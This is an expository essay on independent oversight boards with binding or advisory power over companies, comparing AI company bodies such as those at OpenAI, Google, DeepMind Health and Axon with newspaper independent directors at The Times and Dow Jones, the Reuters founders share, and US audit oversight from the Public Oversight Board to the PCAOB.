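# Independent standards boards with binding power over a company's safety and public-interest commitments

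## What an independent standards board is and why companies accept one

An independent standards board is a body, separate from a company's board of directors, that holds the company to its published commitments on safety or the public interest and can make binding decisions on at least some matters. A commitment here is a promise that outsiders can check the company's conduct against, such as a newspaper owner's promise not to interfere with the editor or an AI company's promise to test a new model for certain dangers before releasing it. A decision is binding if law or contract requires the company to carry it out, even if its managers disagree. A board may have binding power over a few matters and only make recommendations on the rest.

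Companies also deal with older and more familiar kinds of overseer, which differ in who chooses them and in what they can require.

| Body | Who usually chooses it | What it can require of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Shareholders | Anything lawful, including a change to the company's own promises |
| Board committee | The full board, from among its own members | Whatever the full board delegates, for as long as it delegates it |
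| Advisory panel | Management | Nothing; management may take the advice or leave it |
| Outside auditor | The company under audit | Access to records; the auditor reports, and others decide what to do |
| State regulator | Government | Compliance with public law, usually across a whole industry |
| Standards board | Varies, and much depends on it | Compliance with the company's own commitments, where the board's founding documents give it binding power |

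Oversight bodies do not always fit their labels. Some AI companies describe a committee of their own directors as independent, and regulators have sometimes ordered companies to set up their own oversight boards.

### Why promises fail, and why companies accept a board

A company that promises restraint can later change its mind. It gives up little by keeping the promise while its product is years from sale, but a good deal more once a competitor is selling one. The directors who can then drop the promise answer to owners who may gain if they do.

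*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) treats OpenAI as a warning. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity, and its nonprofit board kept control after 2019, when the company adopted a "capped profit" form to attract capital. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. He returned within days, and new directors eventually replaced the old ones. By October 2024 the company was seeking $6.5 billion from investors and planning to give up the structure that had let the board act. Caputo concludes that the people charged with protecting the public must be insulated from the profit motive and from the chief executive. The episode is also a problem for advocates of strong boards, because OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it,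 but could not make the decision last. Caputo accepts that institutions inside a company may not be enough and that outside regulation remains necessary.

Some companies accept a board because a court or regulator requires it. Those that volunteer mostly want the public to trust them. DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, expected suspicion when it began working with hospitals, because people already worried about how much Google knew about them, so its health division recruited outside reviewers at its launch in 2016. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the reviewers, explains in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that a company earns trust by letting others see whether it deserves it. DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman also wrote in the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) that the company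 needed people "to yell at us".

A second motive is to gain outside expertise. Axon, the American maker of Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) argued that even an industry leader was unlikely to have the necessary expertise and perspective in-house. A third motive is the hope of avoiding legislation. AI companies argued for self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. Caputo argues that companies making this case must first build internal institutions strong enough to stand in the way of large profits. He acknowledges that overseers slow decisions down and use money that could have gone into products that benefit people.

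### Six questions to ask of any board

Whether a board can make a company keep its commitments depends on a few arrangements. Readers can identify them by asking the same six questions about a newspaper, a nuclear plant or an AI developer.

1. Who appoints the members? A chief executive who picks the overseers can pick agreeable ones.
2. Who can remove them, and on what grounds? For-cause removal allows dismissal only for listed reasons such as misconduct or incapacity, never for an unwelcome decision. Staggered terms end in different years, so that no one can replace the whole body at once.
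3. Who pays? A company that renews the budget every year can starve a board that it dislikes. The threat alone may produce capture, the process by which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees.
4. Who writes and amends the standard? If the company can rewrite a commitment shortly before breaking it, the board has nothing left to enforce.
5. Who controls the evaluators? An evaluator is a person or organisation that examines the company's products or conduct and reports what it finds, and a board without evaluators of its own knows only what the company tells it.
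6. What must follow a finding? A finding is a written conclusion that the company did or did not meet a commitment. The company may have to obey it, or may have only a duty to respond, meaning an obligation to answer by a deadline, usually in public and with reasons. It may also be free to ignore it.

Caputo cites the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, as a body with good answers to the second and third questions. Its governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms and can be removed only for cause, and it funds itself with interest from government securities, so it does not need Congress to appropriate money. He contrasts it with OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leadership and directors. The directors could veto management's decisions. But the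 chief executive appointed the advisory group, its membership rotated every year, and no rule protected its members from removal. The directors therefore got the facts they needed to check the chief executive from people he had chosen.

Binding power also needs a legal basis, and there are four main ones:

- A special share, often held in a trust, carries little or no economic value but gives its holder a defined power, such as electing directors or blocking a sale.
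- A contract commits the company to fund the board or obey certain decisions, and the other party can sue if it does not, though Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, limits how far directors can sign away their own judgement.
- A court's or regulator's order imposes oversight on a company, usually to settle a case, and carries penalties for breach.
- A statute creates the body directly, and only the legislature can abolish it.

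Several published proposals would give independent boards binding power over AI companies. Many of the first outside bodies that technology companies set up to oversee their AI work had no such power, and three of them show how much a body can achieve through advice alone.

### Google's external council, 2019

Google announced an AI advisory council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Eight outside experts, including a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a former American diplomat, were to meet four times that year. They were to discuss hard cases, such as facial recognition, under the ethical principles for AI that Google had published in 2018, and contribute "diverse perspectives to inform our work". The announcement did not give them the right to see documents or delay a product, and it did not require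 Google to respond to them.

The argument over its membership ended the council. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week one of the eight had declined the invitation and Google's own staff had started a petition against another, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) adds that the presence of a drone company's chief executive revived worries about military uses of AI. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to Walker's post saying it was ending the council. Google had promised that the council would run for a year, but it was not bound to keep that promise.

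### DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016 to 2018

Nine unpaid reviewers oversaw DeepMind Health, whose main product was Streams, a phone app that used patient records from Britain's National Health Service to alert hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The reviewers signed no confidentiality agreements and could speak to the press whenever they wished. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they spent as they liked on a secretariat and outside experts. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report.

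Few voluntary panels are likely to have done better on the fifth question, control of evaluators. The reviewers hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the locks on the data centre, and published its full report, including the flaws it found. They also commissioned their own legal opinion on whether DeepMind had exceeded its lawful role in handling records from the Royal Free hospital trust in London, which cleared the company. Huppert writes that the panel would have published the opinion whatever its conclusion. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, later reached the same view of DeepMind's role and found that the hospital trust had broken the law.

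In its second year, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) also wrote the standard for its reviews, a set of twelve principles ranging from protecting privacy to taking only a reasonable profit. The company agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. Membership was less independent, since according to the same report new reviewers would serve one year at first and DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on each appointment. The panel could publish its findings but could not make DeepMind act on them. Published criticism in 2017 led the company to overhaul its work with patients and the public, but a year later the reviewers still found a conspicuous gap in what DeepMind told people about its relationship with Google.

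The panel ended when DeepMind moved its Streams business into Google Health, a new unit in California, late in 2018. A company spokesperson said that the panel had suited a British entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort, according to a Financial Times story that BIIA reposted as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Accounts differ on why the panel ended. Huppert attributes it to the reorganisation, while Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes disputes between the panel and DeepMind over access to information, whether recommendations should bind, and DeepMind's independence from Google. Both may be true, and Huppert concedes that there was a problem with access. Because the reviewers had not signed confidentiality agreements, DeepMind could not tell them about confidential matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the decision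 that mattered most was made.

Julia Powles, a research fellow at New York University's law school, told the Financial Times that DeepMind's promise never to connect patients' data with Google was "meaningless without a contractual back-up". DeepMind replied that the data still belonged to the health service and that the law barred other uses, and Huppert agreed that the hospitals remained in control. Contracts and statute therefore gave patients some protection over their data, but they did not protect the panel. Huppert reports that none of the parts of Google that took over the work set up an equivalent.

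### Axon's ethics board, 2018 to 2022

Axon picked the first members of its AI Ethics Board, and later members joined at the suggestion of those already serving. In 2019 the board had eleven members, with backgrounds in policing, computer science and civil liberties. Axon paid each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. Unlike DeepMind's reviewers, they signed limited confidentiality agreements, which let them see products still in development but barred them from discussing any that Axon never brought to market. Some civil rights advocates were reluctant to join partly for that reason. The board's role was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". In return, Axon adopted operating principles, including a commitment to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them.

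For a time, the board's advice influenced Axon's decisions. In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was too unreliable, and performed too unevenly across races and genders, for use on body cameras. Axon agreed the same day to keep the technology off its products (Policing Project, *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras*, 2019).

Axon's AI ethics board broke with the company over a drone armed with a Taser. After more than a year of study, the board voted 8 to 4 in spring 2022 against even a narrow pilot, in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. A few weeks later, a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and public places and link them to AI surveillance. Board members had pleaded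 with him to hold back, and four days after the announcement nine of them resigned. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

Smith paused the project the same day. He said he had meant to start a conversation and regretted that the members had left before Axon could address their technical questions, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon might also have argued that it had announced an idea, not launched a product, and that the board had already discussed a Taser drone. The members would have answered that they had never considered this use of one. No one had authority to decide which reading of the commitment was right. The members' strongest sanction was to resign, which they could do only once.

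The ethics board's opposition led Axon to pause its plan for Taser-armed drones, but not to abandon it. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council under one of its own executive vice presidents. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website, and that the company was still exploring armed drones and had bought a Belgian drone maker, Sky-Hero. Axon's 2019 decision not to put face recognition on its body cameras lasted longer, but it wasn't binding either. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list of about 7,000 people, Sentinel Colorado reported. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Barry Friedman, the ethics board's former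 chair, wanted Axon to publish the evaluations behind that claim.

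## Newspapers: directors and trustees meant to protect editors from owners

Newspaper owners have sometimes accepted outsiders who could block some of their decisions, a power the advisers at Google, DeepMind and Axon lacked. The buyer of a respected paper promises to leave its editor alone, and the seller or the government, doubting the promise, insists that a group of outsiders be able to veto some of the owner's decisions about the editor. Rupert Murdoch's companies accepted two such groups, one in London in 1981 and one in New York in 2007. Both times the editor left within fourteen months of the deal, and the outsiders never voted on whether he should go.

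### The 1981 conditions on The Times

In October 1980 the Thomson Organisation, which owned The Times and The Sunday Times, put both papers up for sale and prepared to close them in March 1981 if no buyer appeared. The winning bidder, Murdoch's News International, already owned the mass-market papers The Sun and the News of the World. The deal would normally have gone to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, but John Biffen, the trade secretary, concluded that both papers were losing money and that an inquiry would take too long. He approved the sale himself on 27 January 1981 and read eight conditions to the House of Commons, in a debate published in Hansard as *Times Newspapers*.

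Under the fourth condition, the editors "shall not be appointed or dismissed without the approval" of a majority of the independent national directors, who were outsiders on the board of the papers' holding company. Biffen raised their number from four to six. The directors would also settle disputes between the editors and the company, and the owner needed their consent to sell either paper. Each editor kept control of political comment, and of staff and content within an annual budget. Biffen had the rules on editorial independence written into the companies' articles of association (their internal constitutions), which the owner could not then change without the government's consent. Hansard records him telling MPs that enforcing the rules would essentially be up to the independent directors.

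These directors sat on the company's own board, so they were not a fully separate standards board, but their positions were well protected. Under the articles that Times Newspapers Holdings (1981) adopted that February, the owner nominated new independent directors, and the sitting ones had to approve them using a special class of "B" shares that only they could hold. If a seat stayed empty for four months, they could fill it without him. A third of them retired each year but could return, and the owner could remove any director except them. He had more influence over their pay, because a shareholders' meeting set the directors' fees and he held nearly all the shares.

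MPs found weaknesses the same afternoon. Jo Grimond, a trustee of The Guardian, said that his paper's trustees chose the editor, while these directors could only accept or refuse the owner's candidate. He said it might be hard to refuse a respectable man who was not the best one. Peter Tapsell, a Conservative who supported the sale, asked in what circumstances an editor could be dismissed, but Biffen had nothing to add to the eight conditions.

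### How Harold Evans left

Murdoch's first editor of The Times was Harold Evans, who had edited The Sunday Times since 1967. Thirty years after Evans's appointment to The Times, both men gave sworn evidence to the Leveson Inquiry, a judge's investigation of the British press, and disagreed about most of what had happened.

Evans told the Leveson Inquiry (*Afternoon Hearing on 17 May 2012*, 2012) that Murdoch was a good owner for six months and then began pressing him to support Margaret Thatcher's government. Evans also said that he never received the annual budget within which he was supposed to be free, so he needed written permission even to send a reporter to a fire.

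The independent directors did win one dispute during Evans's editorship. The company transferred the two papers' titles to News International at a board meeting that, by Evans's account, only two of the nine directors attended. The transfer needed the independent directors' consent, and they forced Murdoch to reverse it. Their veto worked here because the owner had to carry out a formal act that the conditions plainly covered.

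Evans's own departure involved no such act. Early in 1982 his deputy, Charles Douglas-Home, and his managing editor both offered to resign. Murdoch refused their resignations and asked for Evans's instead, according to a history of the paper that Ascherson quotes with some scorn in *Cross Words*. Evans kept working for several days and denied that he was leaving. Lord Robens, one of the independent directors, told reporters that the directors could do nothing "until somebody presses the button", according to a news story in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. On 15 March the paper confirmed that Evans had resigned, and the directors then had to consider Douglas-Home as his successor.

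Evans told the inquiry that, according to Robens, Murdoch had earlier asked the directors to approve the editor's resignation, and they had replied that he would have to ask Evans. If this second-hand account is right, the directors understood that they could refuse a dismissal but that a resignation was the editor's decision. Evans believed that four of them supported him. A fifth had told him not to expect help, and the sixth seat was vacant. Murdoch would probably have lost a vote, but Evans resigned anyway because he was "disgusted, dismayed and demoralised" and no longer wanted to produce a newspaper under those conditions.

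Murdoch said in his defence that the staff had risen against their editor. He told the Leveson Inquiry (*Morning Hearing on 25 April 2012*, 2012) that the home editor, Fred Emery, had warned him of an "insurrection", and that Evans was the only Times editor his company had ever asked to leave. Emery denied using the word. He also insisted that Murdoch had told him the undertakings were not worth the paper they were written on, which Murdoch denied. The two offers of resignation suggest that Evans had lost the support of some senior colleagues. But Time's *Evans is out in London* reported that circulation had risen 6.7% in a year and that his peers had just named him editor of the year. The independent directors' role was to weigh such claims, and they would have had to do so if they had received a proposal to dismiss Evans.

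The government also defended the arrangement. Two weeks later, Biffen told MPs that Evans "was under no obligation to resign" and could have taken his case to the directors (Hansard, 1982). Evans had complained to several directors privately, but no editor had ever used the formal right of appeal, according to the six directors serving in 2011. Biffen was correct about the conditions but less convincing about how editors leave. An owner who controls the money and can summon an editor's staff without the editor's knowledge can make the job unbearable without dismissing anyone.

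Bagnall, Eccles and colleagues, the directors in 2011, conceded in *Witness Statement*, their submission to the Leveson Inquiry, that an owner could remove an editor "by means other than dismissal" and was unlikely to nominate anyone with very different views. They compared their role to a nuclear weapon, useful as a deterrent, and noted that both papers had reported freely on phone hacking at the News of the World, another Murdoch title. That coverage is evidence in the directors' favour, though nobody can tell how much of the papers' freedom was due to them.

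### The government lets the owner go

The conditions lasted 41 years, with one revision. In 2019 the company, by then called News UK, asked for permission to share journalists between the two papers. The culture department found that the 1981 arrangements "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities" (DCMS's *Notice of Acceptance on the Proposed Undertakings* (2019)), and it insisted on changes before agreeing. The new terms, in News UK's *Annex A Times Undertakings*, limited independent directors to nine years and barred anyone who had worked for the Murdoch companies in the previous five years. The directors now had to report to the government on compliance. The clause on editors still covered only appointment and dismissal, as it had when Evans left.

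Less than two years later, News UK asked the government to release it from the undertakings altogether. It argued that print sales were collapsing and that none of its competitors had such costs. DCMS's *Consultation on minded to decision by the Secretary of State* (2021) sets out the advice ministers received. The competition authority found that keeping the papers separate was expensive, but that the independent directors accounted for only a small part of the cost. Ofcom, the media regulator, thought release would give the owner an opening for more influence, but on balance it did not expect harm to the public interest. News UK offered to put similar protections into the editors' contracts, which Ofcom called a good signal of intent but not a firm guarantee.

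The financial case therefore supported merging the newsrooms. Under the undertakings' terms, the minister could have released some of them and kept the rest, but she released them all on 10 February 2022. Hardly anyone objected. Both editors supported the application, and the independent directors wrote that the undertakings were "no longer relevant" (Likierman, in *Annex C Letters from Editors and INDs*). The final consultation drew no responses, according to the *Notice of release from undertakings* (2022). The directors then resigned, and News UK proposed a committee of at least three people to monitor independence and mediate disputes, as Press Gazette's *Directors purge Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch legal undertakings end* reported. The drawback of protection in an editor's contract, obvious after 1982, is that it depends on the editor being willing to fight the owner.

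### The Dow Jones special committee

In 2007 Murdoch's News Corporation agreed to buy Dow Jones, publisher of the Wall Street Journal, for about $5 billion. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, worried about what Murdoch would do to the paper and made the sale conditional on a committee to protect its integrity, according to CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008). Thomas Bray chaired the committee, and the other four members were a former head of the Associated Press, a retired newspaper publisher, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab and a former business school dean (Poynter, 2011).

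On paper, the committee had more power than the directors in London. It had "rights of approval" over the hiring or removal of the managing editor who ran the Journal's news coverage, the editor of its opinion pages, and the managing editor of the company's newswire. Those editors had sole power to hire and fire their staff and could appeal to the committee in a dispute. The committee could also go to court to enforce its decisions (*Meet the Editorial Committee*, 2007).

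The sale closed in December 2007. In early April 2008, two of Murdoch's executives, Les Hinton and Robert Thomson, told the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, that they would prefer an editor of their own choosing, according to a Portfolio magazine report summarised by Talking Biz News (2008). Brauchli, who had held the job for eleven months, agreed to go. The committee found out only afterwards. It met Brauchli and company representatives on 22 April, and his resignation was announced later that day. In his statement, quoted in *Top Editor of Wall Street Journal Resigns* (2008), Brauchli presented the decision as his own, saying he had concluded after the change of ownership that "the time is right to consider new career possibilities".

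News Corporation maintained that Brauchli had resigned, and the Journal's own reporter noted, as Talking Biz News relayed, that the agreement did not specify the committee's role when an editor resigned. But a week after the announcement, the committee declared that the handling of the resignation had "failed to meet the letter and the spirit" of the agreement, according to Newswatch's *WSJ editors resignation process flawed* (2008). It had a reasonable argument, because its veto covered "removal", a broader word than dismissal, and two executives who tell an editor that they want someone else are arguably removing him. The committee took the argument no further, saying there was "no practical way to 'unresign' Brauchli" and start again. Its right to go to court was of little use, because that right applied to the committee's decisions and no one had asked it to make one.

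The committee promised to be more active in the search for Brauchli's successor. It then accepted Thomson, one of the two executives who had pushed Brauchli out, and called him an "excellent choice". According to the marketing news service WARC, the committee also said that the process had been "unacceptable" but that editorial integrity had played no part in the affair, and Hinton apologised. The company could fairly cite the committee's statement on editorial integrity to defend the substance of its actions. Poynter found that the committee had not spoken publicly again by July 2011.

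A veto over dismissal does not cover a resignation, which needs only the editor's consent and which the owner has many ways to encourage. An agreement could narrow this gap by counting any departure at the owner's request as a removal and requiring the owner to notify the overseers before speaking to the editor about leaving. That might have helped at the Journal, where the committee learned of the resignation too late. It would probably not have kept Evans, who resigned although he knew he had enough votes to block his dismissal. After a resignation, overseers can still veto the successor, but in both cases the owner's candidate got the job.

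### The Reuters founders share

When Reuters, the London news agency, prepared to sell shares to the public in the 1980s, it protected itself against owners in general by creating a separate company to hold a single "founders share". According to Thomson Reuters, the holder could stop anyone from owning more than 15% of the agency and could block some amendments to its constitution. The trustees, as the separate company's directors are known, had to use these powers to uphold principles on independence and unbiased news. The founders share gave its holder the power to block, whereas the special share held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives it the power to elect directors.

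The trustees largely choose one another, so an owner has no obvious way to install a friendlier group. A nomination committee selects candidates and the trustees' own board appoints them, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trustees*. The board must have between fourteen and eighteen trustees, and they meet at least twice a year. In January 2026 the board named Stephen Toope as its new chairman (Thomson Reuters, 2026).

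For years the trustees turned away would-be owners by refusing to relax the limit. Then the Thomson Corporation, controlled by the family that had sold The Times to Murdoch, proposed to merge with Reuters. The family would own far more than 15% of the combined company, so the merger needed a waiver from the trustees. They granted it, and the merger took effect in 2008. In a later securities filing, the family and its holding company, Woodbridge, reported owning 70.56% of Thomson Reuters.

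The merger needed the trustees' consent, and they gave it, whereas Murdoch's executives had bypassed the committee in New York. In the trustees' favour, the founders share survived, and they now oversee how the whole merged company applies the principles. But the old limit had prevented anyone from gaining enough power to threaten the agency's independence. With a majority owner, that independence depends much more on the family's restraint and the trustees' readiness to oppose the family.

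## Auditing: from a board the profession could defund to one set up by law

A public company pays an accounting firm to check its accounts, and investors rely on the firm's opinion. Someone therefore has to check that these evaluators do their job properly. From 1977, American accounting firms paid for a board to watch how they policed themselves. In 2000 they refused to pay for a review of their own conduct, and in 2002 the board dissolved itself. Congress then set up a replacement that the government can defund but the firms cannot.

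### The Public Oversight Board, 1977 to 2002

The Public Oversight Board (POB) began as an alternative to legislation. In the 1970s the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, and Senate hearings revealed that companies had hidden bribes to foreign officials from their auditors. When a Senate subcommittee considered regulating auditors in 1977, the profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), offered to regulate the profession itself. Firms that audited public companies joined a new "SEC Practice Section", named after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Every three years each firm had another accounting firm review its quality controls. The POB oversaw these peer reviews on the public's behalf.

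The Public Oversight Board was unusually independent on paper. Its five members set their own budget, chose their fellow members and hired their own staff, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). But the money came from dues paid by about 1,200 member firms, and the board could only monitor and comment, not punish a firm.

In 1978, when the arrangement was new, John Burton, a former SEC chief accountant, warned Congress that people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching" and that a part-time board was a poor substitute for regulation by statute. The POB's last chairman, Charles Bowsher, repeated the warning to the Senate Banking Committee in March 2002 and said it had proved correct. He credited the early peer reviews with real improvements at firms large and small. But the system was weakest on the audits that had gone most obviously wrong. Peer reviewers did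 not look at audits under investigation or in litigation, and the committee that handled alleged audit failures did not normally see the firm's working papers. Disciplinary cases waited, sometimes for years, until lawsuits had ended.

### The review the firms would not fund

In December 1999 the SEC asked the POB to check whether the largest accounting firms were obeying independence rules, which restrict auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit. The SEC had already found breaches at one of them, PricewaterhouseCoopers. The POB drew up a plan for special reviews of the eight largest firms and presented it to the SEC Practice Section.

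On 3 May 2000 the section's director, David Brumbeloe (2000), replied that the section would not pay any invoice that included charges for the special reviews until everyone had agreed to the reviews and their work plan. Because "everyone" included the firms under review, this condition gave them a veto, though they could say that they only wanted to settle the scope of an expensive inquiry before paying for it. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had already been through its own inquiry, broke with the other firms. Its chief executive, James Schiro, offered to pay the firm's share and said that blocking the reviews was "contrary to the profession's interests", according to Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008).

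The SEC negotiated a compromise. In a letter (SEC (2000)), its chief accountant, Lynn Turner, blamed "several firms and the AICPA" for cutting off the money and asked the POB to carry out a narrower review. The board would examine the firms' systems for staying independent, other accounting firms might do the testing, and the public reports would "not disclose violations". Turner also asked the POB to tell him promptly if the firms objected to paying for it. Even this review never happened. The Public Oversight Board describes 21 months of almost no progress after the firms had agreed to it. Separately, negotiations over a formal charter for the board dragged on for more than a year because of objections from the AICPA and the firms. The charter took effect in February 2001 with an initial funding ceiling of $5.2 million.

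The energy company Enron collapsed late in 2001, after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that concealed its debts. On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new private body to regulate auditors. The SEC had discussed the plan with the AICPA and the five biggest firms, but the POB had asked unsuccessfully to take part. Three days after the announcement, the POB's members voted unanimously to disband. Bowsher (2002) told Pitt that they had "no other recourse". The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Pushes Accounting Agenda* (2002) reported that Pitt said he too wanted a body outside the industry's control, while Bowsher believed the plan would increase the industry's influence.

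The POB kept the rest of its budget after the firms refused to pay, and it lasted two more years. Its members named Pitt's plan as the immediate cause of its end and the refusal as one of three other causes. But the firms had stopped an inquiry into their own conduct by refusing to pay one category of invoice. The board's power to set its own budget did not help, because it had no way to collect the money.

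### What Congress built instead

Before it closed, the POB recommended a successor whose funding would be "beyond the reach of the profession". Congress followed much of this advice in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB enforces public rules on a whole industry, so it is closer to a state regulator than to a standards board for one company, but it is relevant here because it oversees evaluators.

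The SEC appoints the five members after consulting the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve. They serve staggered five-year terms, and only two may be accountants by profession. For the first board, SEC chairman Pitt championed William Webster, a former head of the FBI and the CIA, as chairman, but an accounting firm then accused Webster of making misleading statements about his time as a director of a troubled company. Pitt resigned, and Webster quit the board a week later, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Webster quits post at new accounting oversight board*.

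Most of the PCAOB's money comes from an "accounting support fee" that public companies and securities brokers must pay. The 2026 fee was $306.0 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million and brokers and dealers owed the rest (SEC (2026)). Audit firms pay registration and annual fees, but they cannot cut off the main source of funds as they did in 2000. The SEC must approve both the budget and the support fee every year.

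The PCAOB's own inspectors make annual visits to firms that audit more than 100 public companies and visit other firms at least once every three years. They choose a sample of audits and read the files to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB also writes the auditing standards, subject to SEC approval, and can demand documents and testimony. Under the limits set in 2002, it can fine a firm up to $15 million and an individual up to $750,000. It can also bar people from the industry or revoke a firm's registration, which would stop the firm from auditing public companies. The SEC can review and change these penalties.

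An inspection report has a public part on flaws in individual audits and a second part on the firm's system of quality control. Under the Act, the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within twelve months. The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems and lets the PCAOB threaten those that delay with publication. But investors may never learn that a firm had serious problems, or may learn only long afterward. In October 2011 the PCAOB published quality control criticisms of Deloitte from a report completed in May 2008, the first such release for one of the four largest firms.

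Disciplinary cases are also confidential until the firm settles or the PCAOB reaches a final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said in March 2026 that firms therefore drag out cases to delay disclosure for years, according to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

Congress still lets companies hire and pay their own auditors, which is one of the oldest conflicts of interest in the profession. The PCAOB checks the auditors' work afterwards. An experiment in Gujarat, India, instead changed who chose and paid pollution auditors. Some advocates of an AI audit standards board have borrowed the PCAOB's approach.

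### Two layers of protection, and then none

Congress tried to protect PCAOB members from political pressure. The SEC could remove a member only for wilfully breaking the law, wilfully abusing the office, or failing without good reason to enforce the rules. It had to hold a hearing first, and the member could challenge the result in court.

Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, challenged this protection after the PCAOB criticised its audits and opened an investigation. The firm and a nonprofit group it belonged to argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to control the officials who use it. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

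The Court objected to two layers of for-cause protection. The SEC could not dismiss a PCAOB member without cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could not dismiss an SEC commissioner without cause either. If a PCAOB member neglected the job, the president could not remove that member, or remove the commissioners merely because they saw no reason to act. Earlier decisions had allowed one layer of protection, but the majority held that two left the president unable to answer for how the law was enforced.

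The government replied that the SEC already controlled the PCAOB through its budget and rules. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the SEC could not supervise individual members "if it must destroy the Board in order to fix it". The four dissenters thought the extra layer made little practical difference to the president's control. The Court struck down only the removal restrictions, so the PCAOB kept its powers, but the SEC could now dismiss its members at will.

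The remaining layer of protection has since come into doubt. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. By statute he needed a reason such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the firings on 29 June by six votes to three. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which independent agencies had relied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent lists the SEC among the agencies whose protection is now uncertain, as the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes. If a president can dismiss SEC commissioners at will, he or she can also insist that they dismiss members of the PCAOB.

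*Slaughter* probably does not help the PCAOB, even though its members would have only one layer of protection if Congress restored their tenure and the SEC had none. Roberts wrote that officials under the president's "general administrative control" must be removable at will, and it is hard to argue that an inspector with power to fine firms falls outside that description. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve, the usual model of secure tenure, is an exception.

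These decisions concern federal officials who exercise executive power, so they do not stop a company from agreeing in a contract or trust deed that members of a private board can be removed only for cause. In the United States, a statute can give an oversight body compulsory funding and legal force, but a private agreement may now give its members better protection from removal.

### The stolen inspection lists

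Inspections work partly because firms do not know in advance which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained that information, according to its 2019 settlement with the SEC. After doing badly in inspections, KPMG recruited a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, in 2015, and he brought confidential inspection plans with him. Other PCAOB staff later leaked lists of the audits due for inspection, and one of the leakers also joined KPMG. In 2016, senior partners used a list to have colleagues recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived.

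The scheme came to light in early 2017, after a KPMG partner who had received a tip from the latest list reported it. The firm told the authorities and dismissed several senior people. It later paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams.

The firms could no longer withhold the overseer's budget, but they could still hire its employees. Inspectors need to understand auditing, and the firms they inspect are the obvious employers for people who do. Secure funding does little to prevent this form of capture. Telling fewer people which audits will be inspected would help. So would longer waiting periods before inspectors can join an inspected firm, though these would make it harder to recruit experienced inspectors.

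### Whether inspections improved audits

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they look for signs of it. One sign is a "going-concern" opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the next year. An auditor who wants to keep a client may be reluctant to give one.

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, studied the more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing public companies after the Act. They used peer reviews, inspection reports and other measures to compare these firms with small auditors that stayed, and found that those that left had been of lower quality. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions than the old ones had been. DeFond and Lennox concluded that the prospect of inspection had driven weak auditors out.

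However, the Act changed many things at once. It introduced new duties on internal controls and required executives to certify their companies' accounts, and small firms may have left because the work had become too expensive. Warnings can also be wrong, so the increase may partly reflect more cautious auditors.

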